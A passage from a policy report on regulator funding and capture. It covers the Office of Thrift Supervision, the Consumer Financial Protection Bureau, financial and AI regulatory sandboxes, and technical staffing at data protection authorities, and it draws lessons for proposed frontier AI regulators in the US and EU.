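The AI Office also cannot easily gain experience by pursuing swindlers. Its first serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, and its lawyers did not choose the facts. It could still follow the SEC in narrowing the legal question and leave the research exemption for a better case. American AI companies can ask their own government to intervene with Brussels, whereas American utilities had no foreign government to intervene for them with the SEC. On the other hand, the AI Office can seek large fines, while the SEC had to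 build its credibility without any.

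## Two US financial regulators compared: the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress funded the early SEC from the federal budget but gave two later financial regulators other sources of money. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks from 1989 to 2011, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which opened in 2011 and took over part of the OTS's work, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Relying on fees gave the OTS a reason to please its banks. The CFPB had no such reason, but its funding did not protect it from a hostile director.

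### Banks that could choose their regulator

A thrift is a savings bank that lends mainly to home buyers. Hundreds of thrifts failed in the 1980s, and in 1989 Congress replaced their regulator with the OTS, a bureau of the Treasury Department. Each thrift paid the OTS a regular fee, and larger thrifts paid more.

A fee like this doesn't have to make a regulator lenient if companies must pay it whatever the regulator decides. The OTS even charged poorly rated thrifts extra. But American banks can change their regulator by changing their charter. A thrift that disliked the OTS could become a national bank, supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the OTS would lose the whole fee.

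Suppose a thrift pays the OTS $10 million a year, and a poor rating would raise that to $15 million. If the rating also creates a 40% chance that the thrift will leave, the OTS can expect only $9 million, so it loses money by giving the poor rating. It breaks even when the chance is one in three. Over several years the break-even chance is lower, because the surcharge ends when the rating improves but a thrift that has left may never come back.

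The OTS had little money to spare. *Banking Regulator Played Advocate Over Enforcement* (Appelbaum and Nakashima, Washington Post, 2008) reported that the agency cut a quarter of its 1,200 staff between 2001 and 2004, while the assets of the firms it supervised grew by half. In 2003 its director, James Gilleran, posed with a chainsaw over a stack of regulations, next to banking lobbyists holding garden shears.

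Washington Mutual was by far the most important source of revenue for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008, but their superiors did little to make the bank correct them. Those superiors also obstructed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which would have had to pay depositors if the bank failed, when it tried to examine the bank more closely. John Reich, the OTS director at the time, called the bank his "largest constituent" in an internal email. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

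### Countrywide, IndyMac and AIG

Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, changed its charter in March 2007 and moved to OTS supervision. Until then, the OCC had supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve its parent company. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, quoted an internal Countrywide paper in its 2011 report. According to the paper, the OTS was less intrusive than the Federal Reserve in supervising parent companies and rarely carried out extensive on-site inspections. Appelbaum and Nakashima reported that the OTS had presented itself to Countrywide as the less antagonistic regulator.

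By Carpenter and Moss's test, Countrywide's switch of regulators is the strongest evidence of capture in the Office of Thrift Supervision's history, because the company deliberately sought weaker supervision and got it. The evidence that the switch caused much harm is weaker, because Countrywide had already made most of its bad loans under its previous regulators and agreed to sell itself to Bank of America in January 2008.

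IndyMac, a Californian thrift, illustrates how far OTS officials would go to avoid acting against a bank. In May 2008 its auditors were about to make adjustments that would have pushed its capital at the end of March below the level the law calls "well capitalised". A bank below that level needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers, which supplied more than a third of IndyMac's deposits. The Treasury Department's inspector general found that the OTS's western regional director, Darrel Dochow, let the bank count $18 million received from its parent company in May as if it had arrived by 31 March.

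IndyMac failed on 11 July 2008, costing the deposit insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion. The $18 million could not have saved the bank, but the backdating kept the FDIC from intervening two months earlier. The inspector general also found backdated capital at several other thrifts, and reported in a separate review of IndyMac's failure that the OTS had taken no enforcement action against the bank until June 2008. Dochow had held a senior post at the agency's predecessor in the 1980s, when it overrode examiners who wanted to seize Lincoln Savings, whose failure was the most notorious of that decade.

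Fees matter less in the case of AIG, the insurance group that the government rescued in September 2008 and eventually supported with commitments of about $182 billion. The OTS supervised the whole group because AIG owned one small thrift. European law required the group to have a supervisor for all its operations, and the OTS assured European authorities that it could do the job. AIG's losses came largely from a subsidiary that sold insurance-like contracts on mortgage securities. Reich told the Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue—no idea" what AIG's liability on those contracts was. The OTS had taken on a job it lacked the expertise to do, as a small AI agency might if it agreed to vouch for a frontier model.

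### Other regulators failed too

The OTS's defenders can point out that banks under other regulators also got into trouble in the crisis. The OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised Citigroup and Wachovia, which both came close to collapse. The SEC oversaw the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. The Federal Reserve had the power to restrict abusive mortgages from 1994 but did not use it broadly until July 2008.

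Comparing regulators by the banks that failed makes the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) look uniquely bad, because Washington Mutual, which it supervised, held more than four-fifths of the assets of all the banks that failed in 2008. But this comparison leaves out Citigroup, which other regulators supervised, because the government rescued it. *Requiem for a Regulator* (Donelson and Zaring, 2011) compared the OTS's record with those of its rivals and found little evidence that it had done worse.

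The comparison also weakens the simple argument that fees caused the failures. Bank fees also funded the OCC, but the Federal Reserve did not depend on them and the SEC got its money from Congress. A rival explanation is that the regulators believed in lighter regulation, as Gilleran and Reich did. So did Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve until 2006.

Even so, the OTS's funding probably did some damage. The Federal Reserve wasn't strict even though industry didn't control its funding, but it had no financial reason to call a bank its constituent. Fees seem most dangerous when a few companies pay a large share of them and could leave. The OTS was in this position, with a shrinking industry and one bank paying about a seventh of its budget. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish it, and in July 2011 its work passed to the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the new Bureau.

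### Building the Bureau

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers, which was a secondary task for most of them. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a single agency in 2007. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, and Warren led the team that set it up.

Each quarter, the Bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount "reasonably necessary" to run the Bureau, up to an annual cap. From 2013 the cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which came to about $598 million in the first year. Banks could not threaten to withhold fees, and Congress could not cut the budget in its yearly spending bills. Penalties went into a separate fund for victims, so the Bureau had no financial reason to seek large ones.

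The Act gave the Bureau a year to open its doors. Examiners and lawyers transferred from the existing agencies, including the OTS, so on the first day it had people who knew how to inspect a bank. It also had to match the Federal Reserve's pay, which is well above the ordinary federal scale. The approximate numbers of staff were:

| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | 660 |
| September 2012 | 970 |
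| September 2013 | 1,330 |
| September 2016 | 1,650 |
| September 2019 | 1,450 |
| Early 2025 | 1,700 |

The Bureau's staff shrank after 2016, following a hiring freeze under a new administration. Even with transferred staff, the Bureau had taken two years to double in size, which suggests that a new AI regulator may not be ready within months.

The Bureau hired designers and programmers as employees, some on two-year fellowships, where many agencies would have used contractors. They built a public database of consumer complaints, which opened in June 2012 and gave the Bureau a steady supply of leads. Staff tested drafts of a simpler mortgage form on borrowers before the Bureau required lenders to use it. Under Rohit Chopra, director from 2021, the Bureau assigned technologists to its examination and enforcement teams, so that lawyers had colleagues who could read a company's code.

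### The first case

On 18 July 2012, almost a year after it opened, the Bureau announced its first enforcement action, against Capital One. The case concerned extras that the bank sold with its credit cards, such as insurance that covered payments if the customer lost a job.

When people with low credit scores or low credit limits phoned to activate a card, the bank's call-centre contractors pitched these products to them. According to the Bureau, the contractors told callers that the products would improve their credit scores, were free or were compulsory. They enrolled some people without their consent, and sold job-loss cover to people who were already unemployed and could never claim on it.

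Bureau examiners discovered this during an inspection. They had a legal right to the records of both the bank and its contractors, so they did not have to wait for a whistleblower or persuade a judge to order disclosure. Capital One settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to refund about $140 million to two million customers, or $70 each on average, and to pay the Bureau a $25 million penalty. The bank sent out the refunds without requiring customers to claim them, and an independent auditor checked that it complied. The OCC, which had also investigated, imposed a further $35 million penalty.

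The case had several advantages for a new agency. The law against deceiving customers was decades old, so nobody could complain that the Bureau had invented a rule. The victims were sympathetic, and the harm was easy to explain to a journalist. The OCC had supervised national banks since the Civil War, and its participation made it harder to portray the Bureau as reckless. The penalty was small beside Capital One's 2011 profit of about $3 billion, but the refunds took back much of what the bank had gained. Capital One's rivals sold similar products, and Discover and American Express settled comparable cases within three months.

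By settling its first case, the Bureau also avoided a challenge to its director's authority that it might have lost. Republican senators had refused to confirm any director unless Congress changed the Bureau's structure, so President Obama had appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 while the Senate was away. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that other appointments Obama had made on the same day were invalid. A bank that fought the first case could have challenged Cordray's authority without defending its sales calls. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, and he then ratified his earlier decisions.

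By early 2025 the Bureau counted about $21 billion in relief to consumers and about $5 billion in penalties. The relief figure includes cancelled debts and reduced loan balances as well as cash, and some of those debtors would never have paid. It omits the effect of practices that companies stopped because they feared a case, which may well be larger.

### What the industry objected to

Banks and lenders complained that the Bureau made rules through enforcement. An agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a draft and consider comments. If it sues one company instead, other companies learn from the settlement what the law requires, and the company that settles cannot comment.

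PHH, a mortgage company, had the strongest complaint against the Bureau. It had arranged for mortgage insurers to buy reinsurance from a PHH subsidiary, which a 1997 official letter had appeared to allow. The Bureau decided that this was an illegal kickback scheme. An administrative judge ordered PHH to pay about $6 million, and in 2015 Cordray raised the amount to $109 million. A federal appeals court threw out the order because PHH had not had fair notice of the new interpretation.

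In 2013 the Bureau also issued a bulletin holding car-loan companies responsible for racial disparities in the interest rates that dealers charged, and followed it with a $98 million settlement with Ally Financial. Congress revoked the bulletin in 2018.

The criticism is weaker for cases like the one against Capital One. No regulator can list every misleading sales pitch in advance, and courts have long developed the meaning of deception case by case. An AI regulator that enforces broad duties such as "adequate" risk assessment will face the same criticism, and will be most vulnerable to it where an official has already told companies that a practice was acceptable.

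Critics also objected that one director led the Bureau for a five-year term, that the president could dismiss the director only for serious failings, and that Congress did not control the budget. Supporters replied that the director reported to Congress twice a year and that a council of other regulators could veto the Bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote. The council never used the veto, so this power was a weak check.

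### Two Supreme Court rulings

Seila Law, a California law firm that had refused to give the Bureau documents, challenged the director's protection from removal in the Supreme Court. In June 2020 the Court ruled five to four that the president must be able to remove at will a single official with such extensive executive power. It struck down the protection but left the rest of the Bureau intact.

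Payday lenders then challenged the bureau's funding in court. In 2022 a federal appeals court agreed that Congress had unconstitutionally given up its control of public money. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the Constitution requires only a law that identifies a source of money and authorises spending it for stated purposes.

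The second ruling secured the Bureau's funding, but the first had already given the president control over it. Since the director requests the funds, a president who can appoint and dismiss the director at will can also cut the budget to nothing. As early as January 2018, Mick Mulvaney, an acting director who had opposed the Bureau as a congressman, requested zero dollars for a quarter. He used up the reserves instead, and the Bureau kept operating.

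### Cutting back the Bureau from 2025

President Trump dismissed Chopra on 1 February 2025. Within a week Russell Vought, the White House budget director, was acting head of the Bureau. Vought told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed no more money for the next quarter, ordered staff to stop most work and closed the headquarters. Technologists were among the first people he dismissed.

The Bureau also dropped many of its cases. In January it had sued Capital One again, alleging that the bank had cost savers more than $2 billion by keeping them in accounts that paid far less interest than its newer ones. In late February the Bureau dropped the suit and gave up the right to bring the same claims again. New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts in May.

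In April the CFPB's leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 people and keep around 200. Federal judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the dismissals in a case brought by the employees' union. A panel of the appeals court sided with the government in August, but in December the full court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case.

In a July 2025 budget law, Congress also cut the Bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses. In November the Justice Department argued that the Bureau could not draw any money. The statute refers to the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department read as profits, and the central bank had made none since 2022. Jackson rejected that reading on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The Bureau entered 2026 with its statute intact, but most of its jobs depended on a court order and it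 did little of its former work.

For 14 years, the funding design kept Congress from cutting the Bureau's budget through annual spending bills and banks from punishing it by switching to another regulator. But it could not protect the Bureau from a president who wanted it closed or a Congress willing to rewrite the funding formula. Supporters of the cuts would call this accountability, since voters had elected both. Still, companies had learned that an agency that took years to build could stop most of its enforcement within weeks, which makes it cheaper to wait for the next election than to settle.

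### Three proposals for a frontier AI regulator

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like Britain's institute, tests models but cannot penalise anyone.

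| Proposal | Who examines the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

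The debate has mostly been about regulators' powers. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act promises civil penalties and emergency authority but does not mention a budget (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The history of the FRONTIER Act suggests how easily funding can disappear. A draft of June 2026 would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and verification organisations. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, roughly what the Bureau spent per head in 2024, the $100 million would pay for about 250 people, which would be a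 good start and considerably more than the whole EU AI Office employs.

The version introduced in July dropped nearly all of this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill created the new regulator in a single line of the definitions, with no authorised budget, no special hiring powers and very limited fees. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its head, an Under Secretary for AI Security, without the Senate approval required for every other under secretary in the department. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold above which the law covers a model but could not lower it. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, as *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms, whereas the Bureau, with experienced staff and secure funding, took two and a half years to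 finish its main mortgage rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and whether the money and hiring powers return will matter as much as any change to its safety provisions.

Funding an AI regulator through fees from developers would be risky because the industry is even more concentrated than the thrifts were. If five developers paid equal shares, each would supply 20% of the fee income, more than Washington Mutual ever supplied to the OTS. Unlike a thrift, though, an American AI company could not take its fee to a rival federal regulator. A formula fixed in the statute would reduce the danger, provided that neither the regulator nor the companies could negotiate the amount.

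The OTS was undermined because firms could choose their regulator, and the same problem could recur with the independent organisations that the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on to examine models. If developers can choose and pay their examiners, the examiners will compete for their business as the OTS competed for Countrywide's. This is already close to happening. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The July FRONTIER text called for rules on conflicts of interest, and the regulator could go further by assigning examiners itself.

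The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be closer to the Bureau's bank examiners, whose inspection led to the Capital One case. They would work for the government and see models before the company used them, even internally. Inspectors stationed permanently inside a company may come to share its outlook, so the agency would have to rotate them. The bill would give many of its powers to CAISI, which already has staff, just as the Bureau started with transferred staff. However, the LessWrong post describes CAISI as under-resourced and notes that it recently lost Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait given the pace of AI, but the Bureau took a year to open and two years to bring a case.

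None of the proposals addresses presidential control of the regulator, the problem that crippled the Bureau. A regulator inside the Commerce Department answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss, and the president's interest in a leading AI company may change from one month to the next. Congress cannot solve this by copying the Bureau's original design, because the Seila Law ruling forbids giving that much power to a single director whom the president cannot remove at will. It could at least require the Senate to confirm the regulator's head, and write the most important duties as deadlines that outsiders can enforce in court. The Bureau's employees kept their jobs through 2025 largely because a judge could point to tasks that the statute required.

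States may be a better safeguard against lapses in federal enforcement. The June draft would have let state attorneys general share enforcement and receive companies' confidential safety reports, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", as Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office put it in its *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026). The July version would have barred states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. The current bills drop that restriction. A state's lawyers could hardly test a frontier model themselves, but if they already held the developer's safety reports, they could continue a case that the federal government had dropped, as New York did against Capital One.

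## Regulatory sandboxes from British finance to the AI Act

In a regulatory sandbox, officials meet a company before its product goes on general sale, supervise a limited test and help the company comply. The examiners who caught Capital One, by contrast, were checking sales the bank had already made. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016. More than 50 countries followed, and the EU's AI Act now requires member states to run sandboxes for AI.

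Supporters claim that sandboxes help companies and teach regulators. Economists have measured the help to companies with some care. Teaching regulators matters more to a new AI agency that is short of expertise, but there is little evidence that sandboxes do this.

### How the British sandbox works

In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) divide the sandbox process into application, selection, testing and exit. Any kind of firm can apply, from a start-up to a large bank. The first group included HSBC and Lloyds (Ellis, *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*). The FCA looks for a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, a well-developed test plan and enough protection for the customers involved. The firm must also need the FCA's help.

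Each accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test, explains which rules apply and assists with the paperwork for authorisation, the licence most financial firms need. The FCA may give an unlicensed firm temporary permission for the activities in the test.

A firm's sandbox test should be small and have a clear objective, such as reducing costs to consumers, according to Financial Planning Today's *600 firms use FCA's regulatory sandbox*. The firm tries its product on a limited number of real customers for about six months and reports regularly to the FCA, which does not insure those customers against losses. The firm then submits a final report, leaves the sandbox and can apply for a permanent licence.

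The FCA chose firms in cohorts until 2021 and has since taken applications all year round. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, gives these figures:

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1–5 (2016–19) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Cohorts 6–7 (2020–21) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
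| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The recent shares may rise, because the FCA had not yet decided some applications and publishes a firm's name only when testing begins. The scheme has admitted about 200 firms in ten years, and Financial Planning Today's headline figure of 600 is closer to the number that applied. Not every accepted firm runs a test. Of the 50 firms accepted in the first year, 41 did, according to Financial Reporter's *90% of FCA's Sandbox firms heading towards launch*.

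### What companies gained

About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first cohort moved towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after the test. ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* gives a later figure of 60% for firms that made "positive progress", which includes partnerships and industry recognition as well as launches. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports that firms that completed testing received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. All these figures overstate the sandbox's effect, because the FCA picks promising firms that would probably have attracted money anyway.

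Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing firms that the FCA had accepted at different times. In late 2017, for example, a firm from the first cohort had been in the sandbox and a firm from the fourth had not. If funding then grew faster at the first firm, the sandbox is a plausible reason. In simplified form, the authors estimated

log(1 + K) = β × E + firm effect + quarter effect

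where K is the capital a firm raised in a quarter, and E is 1 once the firm has entered the sandbox and 0 before. The firm effect removes permanent differences between firms, and the quarter effect removes swings that hit all of them.

Among 56 firms with usable data from 2014 to mid-2019, entering the sandbox was associated with an estimated 15% rise in capital raised, or about $700,000 at the average deal. The probability of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years. A comparison of sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered also showed a rise of about 15%.

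The gains were larger for young firms and for funding from foreign and first-time investors. They were about half as large when the chief executive had a background in financial law. This pattern suggests that the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm and reduces its managers' need for legal advice.

I trust the direction of this result more than its size. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and with so many zeros the value of β depends partly on whether K is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. Two models that handle zeros differently did give similar results. A firm may also enter the sandbox when its product is ready and it would have sought funding anyway, and it is acknowledged in the paper that entry was not random. In the same study, 75% of sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of similar firms outside, but that comparison cannot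 remove the effect of the FCA's selection.

The authors thought it was too early to measure the effect on consumers or competition, and they did not study the FCA itself. Investors may put more money into a product that is bad for its customers.

The Review of Finance published the study in 2024. The same team had found that fintech funding rose in countries that opened sandboxes, though governments may open sandboxes where the industry is already growing. The legal scholars Ross Buckley, Douglas Arner, Robin Veidt and Dirk Zetzsche argued in 2020 that innovation hubs, where companies can ask the regulator questions, provide most of the benefits that people credit to sandboxes, with fewer drawbacks. The British study did not compare the sandbox with a hub, so it can't show whether they are right.

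### What regulators learned

If sandboxes teach regulators, there should be evidence of it, such as a training course for inspectors or a rule that officials rewrote after a test. The FCA's figures count applications, acceptances and launches, so they don't measure this. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on AI sandboxes, draws on research that separates what individuals learn from whether policy changes. A case officer may learn a technology well and then leave, perhaps for a company, before the agency has changed anything.

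Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, offers better evidence. It set up a sandbox for AI in 2020, before the AI Act, and publishes reports on its projects. In one project, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away, so that caseworkers could skip unnecessary meetings. The report concluded that the administration had a legal basis for using such a model to support caseworkers' decisions, but that its legal basis for training the model on past claimants' records was less certain.

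The participant presumably did not welcome this conclusion, but it was useful to any public body with a similar plan and showed legislators a gap in the law. Because the participant was a public body, the case reveals less about how a regulator would treat a company with investors waiting.

Luxembourg's data protection authority also runs a sandbox, which focuses on legal advice, according to *Unlocking Innovation*. Legal advice requires lawyers more than computing power, so a small authority can provide it.

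### Spain's AI sandbox

Spain created its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal (BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023)). Companies would try out the draft requirements for high-risk AI, and the government would use the results to write guides for everyone else (PwC's *Creación del Sandbox Regulatorio* (2023)). Unlike the British sandbox, which tests products on customers, the Spanish one mainly tested whether companies could meet the requirements.

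The digital ministry took more than a year to open the first call, which accepted applications from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024). By April the ministry had selected 12 systems. One of them, MoGIA-MetCare from the company Made of Genes, combines clinical data with laboratory and genetic markers to estimate a person's risk of diseases such as diabetes. The ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups at the first meeting (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). That is twice the number of systems, so some projects were probably joint.

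Participants first received publicly funded training and advice. They then worked out which of the Act's obligations applied to them, checked their systems against those obligations and adapted the systems. Eleven of the 12 systems completed the programme, and the secretary of state for AI presented the diplomas on 12 June 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital.

AESIA, which still has no power to fine anyone, had published the 16 guides in December 2025. The guides, which datos.gob.es (2026) describes one by one, are not binding. The first introduces the Act, and the second uses examples and decision trees to help a company work out whether its system is high-risk. Most of the others cover one requirement each, such as risk management, human oversight, training data, accuracy, cybersecurity or the reporting of serious incidents. The last explains how to use 13 checklists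 that help a company find gaps in its own compliance.

The guides are the clearest product of any AI sandbox so far, and companies had little other guidance when they were published. The first of the delayed European standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Rozanska, in *AESIA's AI Guidelines*, expects the Spanish guides to influence other regulators, and datos.gob.es expects the lessons to inform the European Commission's own guidelines.

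The guides are weaker evidence that the sandbox taught officials something. The government had planned from the start to write guides, so it would have published some whatever happened in the tests. The ministry says its staff improved them during the sandbox, and comparing the drafts from before and after would show how much. The participants were also volunteers and mostly small companies, so officials will have learned much about what confuses willing start-ups but little about how reluctant large companies hide faults.

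### The duty in the AI Act

As amended, the European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires each member state to have at least one national AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The AI Office may also open one for the AI systems it supervises. The authority and the company agree on a plan, which can include testing in real-world conditions. Afterwards the authority must write an exit report on the results. The company can show this report to the officials and certification bodies that later check its product, and they must take it "positively into account".

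A sandbox participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act. If another regulator, such as a data protection authority, took an active part and gave guidance, it cannot fine the participant under its own law either. The participant remains liable for damage its experiment does to third parties.

This protection seems fair, since a regulator should not punish a company for following its advice. The mortgage company PHH won a court case against the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on similar grounds. But it is unclear whether the protection continues after a company leaves the sandbox and sells the product. If it does, favourable guidance on an early version could be very valuable, and companies would have good reason to get it in writing.

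The original deadline was 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed on the delay in May.

That sandbox was Spain's, and its first round ended the following month. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites a count from August 2025 in which five other states were setting up sandboxes, four had declared that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. Including Spain, that makes 26 states, one short of the EU's 27. The Future of Life Institute had also listed Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. The disagreement probably depends on whether one counts sandboxes that predate the Act's rules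 or deal mainly with privacy law. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a German pilot project that simulated a sandbox.

Sandboxes also take staff time. Marcelin reports a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. The FCA has enough staff to give every company a case officer, but an agency with fewer than 40 people would have to move staff from inspection or guidance to do so. But if authorities have no high-risk cases before December 2027, a sandbox is one of the few ways for their staff to practise on real systems.

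### Can a sandbox lead to capture?

Sandboxes put officials and companies in close contact, which is one of the conditions under which regulatory capture develops. The case officer's job is to help the firm succeed, but the same agency may later have to investigate it. The FCA also gives the firms it admits an advantage over those it turns away, perhaps 15% more capital if the British estimate is right. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that investors may treat acceptance as an endorsement by the regulator.

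The regulator also acquires a stake in the results. If one of the 11 Spanish systems later turns out to discriminate, AESIA will have to act against a company that received a diploma from the secretary of state who oversees the agency. Officials would almost certainly recognize the awkwardness, though no one has shown that a minister told AESIA to go easy on such companies.

Another difficulty is that learning from companies can look very much like capture. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning under the AI Act, notes that companies have a critical role in what regulators learn because they have to put every obligation into practice. If a participant persuades officials that a requirement is unworkable and they relax it for everybody, the officials may have corrected a bad rule or accepted a company's excuse. For Carpenter and Moss's test, a sandbox at least makes it easier than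 usual to prove that industry caused the change, since the authority has a record of who said what.

Companies might also look for less stringent sandboxes, Marcelin warns, much as Countrywide looked for a less intrusive bank supervisor. Authorities have a reason to be lenient, because an empty sandbox would embarrass them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, lists attracting providers among the main challenges, along with capacity and coordination. A company that gets a generous exit report in one country could present it to a stricter authority in another.

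The case for capture is so far only theoretical. The British funding figures don't measure how the FCA treated its former participants, and comparing its later enforcement against them with its enforcement against similar firms would show more. Most participants are also small and lack the money and lawyers that made Washington Mutual so important to its regulator. The draft EU rules would give small firms priority and free entry while letting authorities recover costs from larger companies (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*). A sandbox for the largest AI developers would carry a greater risk of capture, because the authority would be the more dependent party.

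The safeguards vary in strength. The FCA limits the length and scale of tests and publishes the names of accepted firms, but not of rejected ones, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose fairly. Under the AI Act, authorities keep all their supervisory powers and can suspend a test if a risk cannot be effectively reduced. They must also publish annual reports, or at least summaries, that cover incidents and lessons. An exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, which makes favours harder to detect. Datatilsynet's published reports show that a regulator can be more open.

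On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every field, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the non-binding principles, sandboxes should have clear entry conditions, procedures to stop harmful experiments and guidance on evaluating the results. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, called the Commission's proposal for the principles "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". If he is right, governments will increasingly use sandboxes to decide which rules to relax, and who takes part will matter more.

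Article 57 does not require an authority to separate the officials who advise a company in the sandbox from those who later inspect it. A large regulator like the FCA or the Bundesnetzagentur could separate them without much trouble. At an agency the size of AESIA, the few engineers who understand a system well enough to investigate it may be the ones who helped the company build its compliance file.

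## Studies of many agencies: budgets, specialist staff and the revolving door

Some other European regulators also have few engineers, as AESIA does, and other agencies also have reasons to be gentle with companies they know well. But studying a single agency cannot show how much either problem matters, because its budget, leaders and legal powers tend to change at the same time. Some researchers have therefore compared many agencies, or thousands of decisions within one.

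### Technology specialists in data protection authorities

In 2021 Ryan and Toner asked Europe's data protection authorities how many of their staff specialised in technology. The authorities reported 293 out of 3,014 full-time staff, or 9.7%. About a third of these specialists worked in Germany, which has state authorities as well as a federal one. Only five EU countries had more than ten specialists, and 15 had four or fewer. Austria, Belgium, Cyprus and Latvia relied on outside consultants.

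Even these figures are probably too high, because although they leave out IT support, they include people who worked on technology policy, research or certification and may never have examined a company's system. Britain's privacy regulator, the largest single authority in Europe at the time, had 13 people in its "cyber" investigations team, 1.7% of its staff. The new AI bodies have a larger share of specialists, about a quarter at the AI Office and 36% at Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. They also need more specialists than privacy regulators do, since many privacy cases, such as Italy's against ChatGPT, depend on missing notices and legal grounds, which take less technical expertise to establish.

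At the European Commission's request, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked data protection authorities how staff shortages affect their work, which head counts cannot show. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) is based on 70 interviews, held between June 2022 and June 2023, with staff from authorities in all 27 member states. At most authorities, the interviewers spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and an official in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions.

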